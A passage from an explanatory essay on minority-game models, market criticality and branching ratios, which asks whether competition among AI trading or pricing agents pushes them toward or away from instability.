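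The behaviour of the whole group depends mainly on the ratio of possible histories to players, 2^M/N. With two strategies each, there is a transition at a ratio of about 0.34. For 101 players, M = 5 gives 0.32, just below it, and M = 6 gives 0.63. The two sides of the transition differ in two ways:

| Ratio | Winning side, given the last M results | Fluctuations in the size of the two sides |
|---|---|---|
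| well below 0.34 | either side equally likely | larger than if players tossed coins |
| near 0.34 | bias just disappears | smallest |
| far above 0.34 | one side more likely | close to coin tossing |

The fluctuations are called volatility, and large ones are wasteful because fewer players win. With 101 players, a 50–51 split produces 50 winners, but a 20–81 split produces only 20.

Volatility is high below the transition because many players act alike. When M is 3, there are only 16 substantially different strategies, but the 101 players hold 202 between them. Many players therefore share a strategy, switch to it at the same time after it has done well, and end up in the majority. When M is 10, there are 2,048 such strategies, so few players share one and they act almost independently. Between these extremes, about as many players use a strategy as use its opposite, and their choices cancel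 out.

In the minority game, the group is best coordinated at the transition. This supports the third premise for the group as a whole, and it shows that a transition need not be disordered.

Whether the transition is also hard to predict depends on what is being predicted, as it did in other systems. The size of the crowd is most predictable there, but the winning side is not. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, found that when a given history recurs above the transition, the side that won last time tends to win again, while far enough below it, the other side tends to win. A forecaster who remembered past outcomes could use either pattern. Challet and Marsili thought it likely that one pattern gives way to the other exactly at the transition, so that both vanish only there. *Quantifying Complexity in the Minority Game* reports that a measure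 of the complexity of the sequence of winners is greatest at a ratio of about 0.34.

This transition is not clearly an edge of chaos, though. The group's long-term behaviour depends on the strategies' starting scores only below the transition. But different starting scores can lead to different lasting patterns without small differences continuing to grow.

### What selection does to the players

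Li, Riolo and Savit added selection to the game in *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*. After every 10,000 rounds, they ranked the players by how often they had won and gave new random strategies to half of the lowest-ranked 10%, 20% or 40%. Everyone kept the same M.

Selection reduced volatility over most of the range. With 101 players and M = 3, deep in the crowded phase, volatility fell to the level of coin tossing after about 40 generations and was well below it after 100. Volatility was still lowest near the transition, which Li and colleagues put at a ratio of about 0.5 instead of 0.34. There the variance was a tenth of that from coin tossing, and the minority usually contained 49 or 50 of the 101 players.

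In the crowded phase, selection first favoured players whose two strategies were similar. Such players can't change their behaviour much, so they can't follow when everyone else switches. New strategies were random, so drift alone would not have changed the average similarity. The result is direct evidence that selection on individuals can favour weaker reactions and make a group more stable.

It also shows that selection need not move a population to the transition. M and the number of players were fixed, so the ratio could not change. The players adapted to the phase they were in, and the winning side remained unpredictable from the last M results even as volatility fell.

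In *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, the same researchers let memory length, M, evolve. Players started with values of M between 1 and 16, and poor players received strategies with a different M. In a game with 401 players, most ended up with memories shorter than the value that is best when everyone shares it, which is about M = 7. Average wealth was high for nearly all values of M up to about one below that value, then dropped sharply.

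Yet the group as a whole did well. When selection acted on only the worst-performing 10% of players, volatility was about as low as in the best games in which all players had the same memory length. A mixed population has no single ratio of histories to players, so its phase can't be identified that way. Selection produced nearly the best group performance without bringing individual players to the critical value of the trait, so the third and fourth premises need to be assessed separately here.

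In another version, the Evolutionary Minority Game, a 3% change in the reward for winning reverses what selection favours. Yeung and Zhang describe players who choose either the side that won the last time the same history occurred or the opposite side. Each player has its own probability of repeating the earlier winner, and changes it if its score falls too low. When a win raises a player's score as much as a loss lowers it, the population splits into players who nearly always repeat and players who nearly always do the opposite. When a win raises the score only 97% as much, most players evolve toward a probability of one half.

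### Entry and exit

Traders can also enter or leave a market, and Bouchaud (2024) explains in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* how this could bring the market to the transition. If there are few traders, prices follow patterns that newcomers can exploit, so more enter. If there are too many, the patterns disappear, trading costs turn profits into losses, and some leave. The number of traders therefore settles near the point where the patterns have just disappeared.

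*Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* studies a market in which speculators may stay out. As more speculators become available, the market gets closer to being unpredictable, until only a negligible fraction of them trade at any time. This is the best argument in the minority-game literature for the fourth premise, and it does not require a heritable trait. Companies that add trading agents while trading is profitable and withdraw them when it isn't could produce the same adjustment.

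But it isn't clear whether a market at this point would be calm or turbulent. In the basic game, volatility is lowest there. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues removed some of the game's unrealistic features and found that extreme price changes and bursts of volatility appear at the transition. They took this as a sign that real markets operate close to a critical state.

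### Are financial markets critical?

Financial markets are a useful comparison because they already contain many competing strategies, and people drop those that lose money. Bouchaud reviews the argument that this selection has brought markets to a critical state. Two observations support it: large price changes follow a power law, and most sudden jumps have no obvious cause in the news.

Statistical models also suggest strong feedback from past volatility to future volatility. Bouchaud reports estimates of at least 0.8 for the feedback parameter, which, like the branching ratio, has a critical value of 1. At 0.8, feedback multiplies the average variance of price changes by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. A similar model, in which firms raise prices in response to one another's increases, gives values between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the country.

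These numbers are high but below the critical value. An average avalanche would contain 5 changes at 0.8 and 20 at 0.95. The estimates may also be too high, because traders who react to the same outside event can appear to be reacting to one another. The same problem complicated the brain recordings.

Bouchaud describes several ways competition could produce this feedback. One involves market makers, which are firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Competition narrows the gap until they barely break even. When prices become more volatile, these firms risk large losses, so they widen the gap or trade less, which makes prices even more volatile.

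Competition can also push a system toward the boundary by reducing its safety margins. Suppose a train can leave only after two others have arrived, and the timetable allows five minutes of slack. If the other trains are three and eight minutes late, this one leaves three minutes late, plus any new delay of its own. Bouchaud and colleagues found that delays die out if slack exceeds a critical amount, and otherwise build up without limit. Operators under competitive pressure keep cutting slack because little goes wrong until they reach that amount. After a major breakdown, regulators usually make them restore the slack.

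Such a system passes through the boundary repeatedly instead of stopping there. Bouchaud calculates that avalanche sizes would then follow a power law with exponent 2 instead of 1.5, and that the whole system would occasionally collapse. In principle, one could use these differences to tell the two cases apart.

In a third mechanism, members of an unstable system fail until the system reaches the boundary. If an ecosystem has too many species to be stable, some die out until the rest can just coexist. In models where the two species in each pair affect each other equally, the surviving community is only barely stable, and a small change in one species can cause further extinctions. Agents in a crowded market might fail in the same way until the rest can just coexist.

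Other explanations don't involve a critical state. A few very large companies could account for much of an economy's fluctuation. Some researchers attribute large price jumps to orders from large investors, but Bouchaud doubts this because such investors split their orders into small pieces. People's daily, monthly and quarterly routines could produce some of the long-lasting patterns in market activity. Or an economy might be permanently unstable, with chaotic fluctuations that continue without outside shocks and don't depend on a nearby boundary.

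Bouchaud, who finds the criticality explanation attractive, concludes that there are "many more narratives than hard empirical evidence" for it. Markets therefore provide plausible mechanisms by which adaptive systems could evolve toward the edge of chaos, but not yet a confirmed example.

### Why competition might make agents less stable

If 20 agents sell similar goods online, and each has a 4% chance of changing its price in response to another's change, the branching ratio, σ, is 19 × 0.04, or 0.76. An average price change then leads to about 4.2 changes in total, counting the first.

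One owner now raises its agent's chance of responding to 6% and wins sales from slower rivals. This increases σ only to about 0.78 and the average avalanche to about 4.5 changes. The owner gets all the benefit of the faster response, while the extra instability harms all 20 owners. The others have the same incentive, and if they all follow, σ rises to 1.14 and a single price change can set off a cascade through most of the market.

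The minority game contains a similar conflict. Challet and Marsili point out that a player benefits from having more strategies, but when every player has more, they all do worse, at least above the transition. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding animals.

Agents also benefit from being hard to predict. A negotiating agent with predictable offers gives its opponent an advantage, and a trading agent that finds a pattern in prices tends to destroy it by trading on it. Selection for profit therefore removes predictable patterns from the group's behavior. In the minority game, this happens even though no player is trying to be unpredictable.

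However, these pressures don't explain why a population would stop at the boundary. If faster reactions were still an advantage when σ was 1, selection would take the population past it into chaos. To stay near the boundary, the population also needs a pressure toward order when σ is above 1. In EvoSK, as Lesmana and colleagues explain, selection rarely removes low-noise agents when σ is above 1, so they accumulate and make the population more orderly. In a market, losses during large cascades might have the same effect, but only if the most reactive agents lost more than the rest, because equal losses would not change the agents' relative success.

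### Why competition might make agents more stable

Someone choosing an agent to handle invoices or book travel will probably prefer one that does the same thing every time over the fastest one. Pilgrim and colleagues found that fining agents for wrong answers made them far more accurate. If customers similarly penalise erratic behaviour, selection will reduce it.

The experiments of Li and colleagues go further, because nobody rewarded stability in them. Strong reactions were harmful in the crowded phase, so players that could not react strongly did better. The same might happen among online sellers if agents that follow every price change end up cutting prices when everyone else does. Whether weaker reactions help an agent depends on whether it does better by moving with the others or against them.

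Operators can also intervene directly. In the example of the 20 sellers, a limit on how often an agent may change its price could lower the chance of a response from 6% back to 4%, and σ back to 0.76. A company that runs all the agents in a team has good reason to impose such limits, since every failure harms it. It will also tend to select whole teams instead of individual agents. A team that often falls into confusion will score badly, and the company will change it.

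However, controlling a system well can remove the information needed to keep controlling it. Bouchaud describes research on balancing a stick on a fingertip. When the stick is almost upright, it moves so little that a person can't judge how quickly it would start to fall, so long steady periods alternate with sudden large errors. The comparison applies to a population of agents that would be unstable on its own and that operators can observe only after a delay, but not to one that operators have made stable by weakening the agents' reactions.

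Operators may also relax their limits because a limit that prevents rare failures looks wasteful while it works. Railways cut slack from their timetables for the same reason. In the sandpile calculations of de Jongh and colleagues, preventing avalanches was worthwhile over a wide range of costs, but a single controller bore both the cost of prevention and the damage. In an open market, an owner who slows down an agent bears the whole cost and receives a small part of the benefit.

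The fifth premise is therefore more likely to hold for an open market with many owners than for a team that belongs to one company. An experiment could test this with price-setting agents whose copies inherit their speed of response with small changes. In one market, each owner would pay only for its own lost sales. In another, whoever set off a cascade would pay for the damage. A third market, with agents removed at random, would show the effect of drift. Comparing paired runs that differed in a single price change would give σ in each generation and show whether it settled near 1, stayed below 1 or rose above it.
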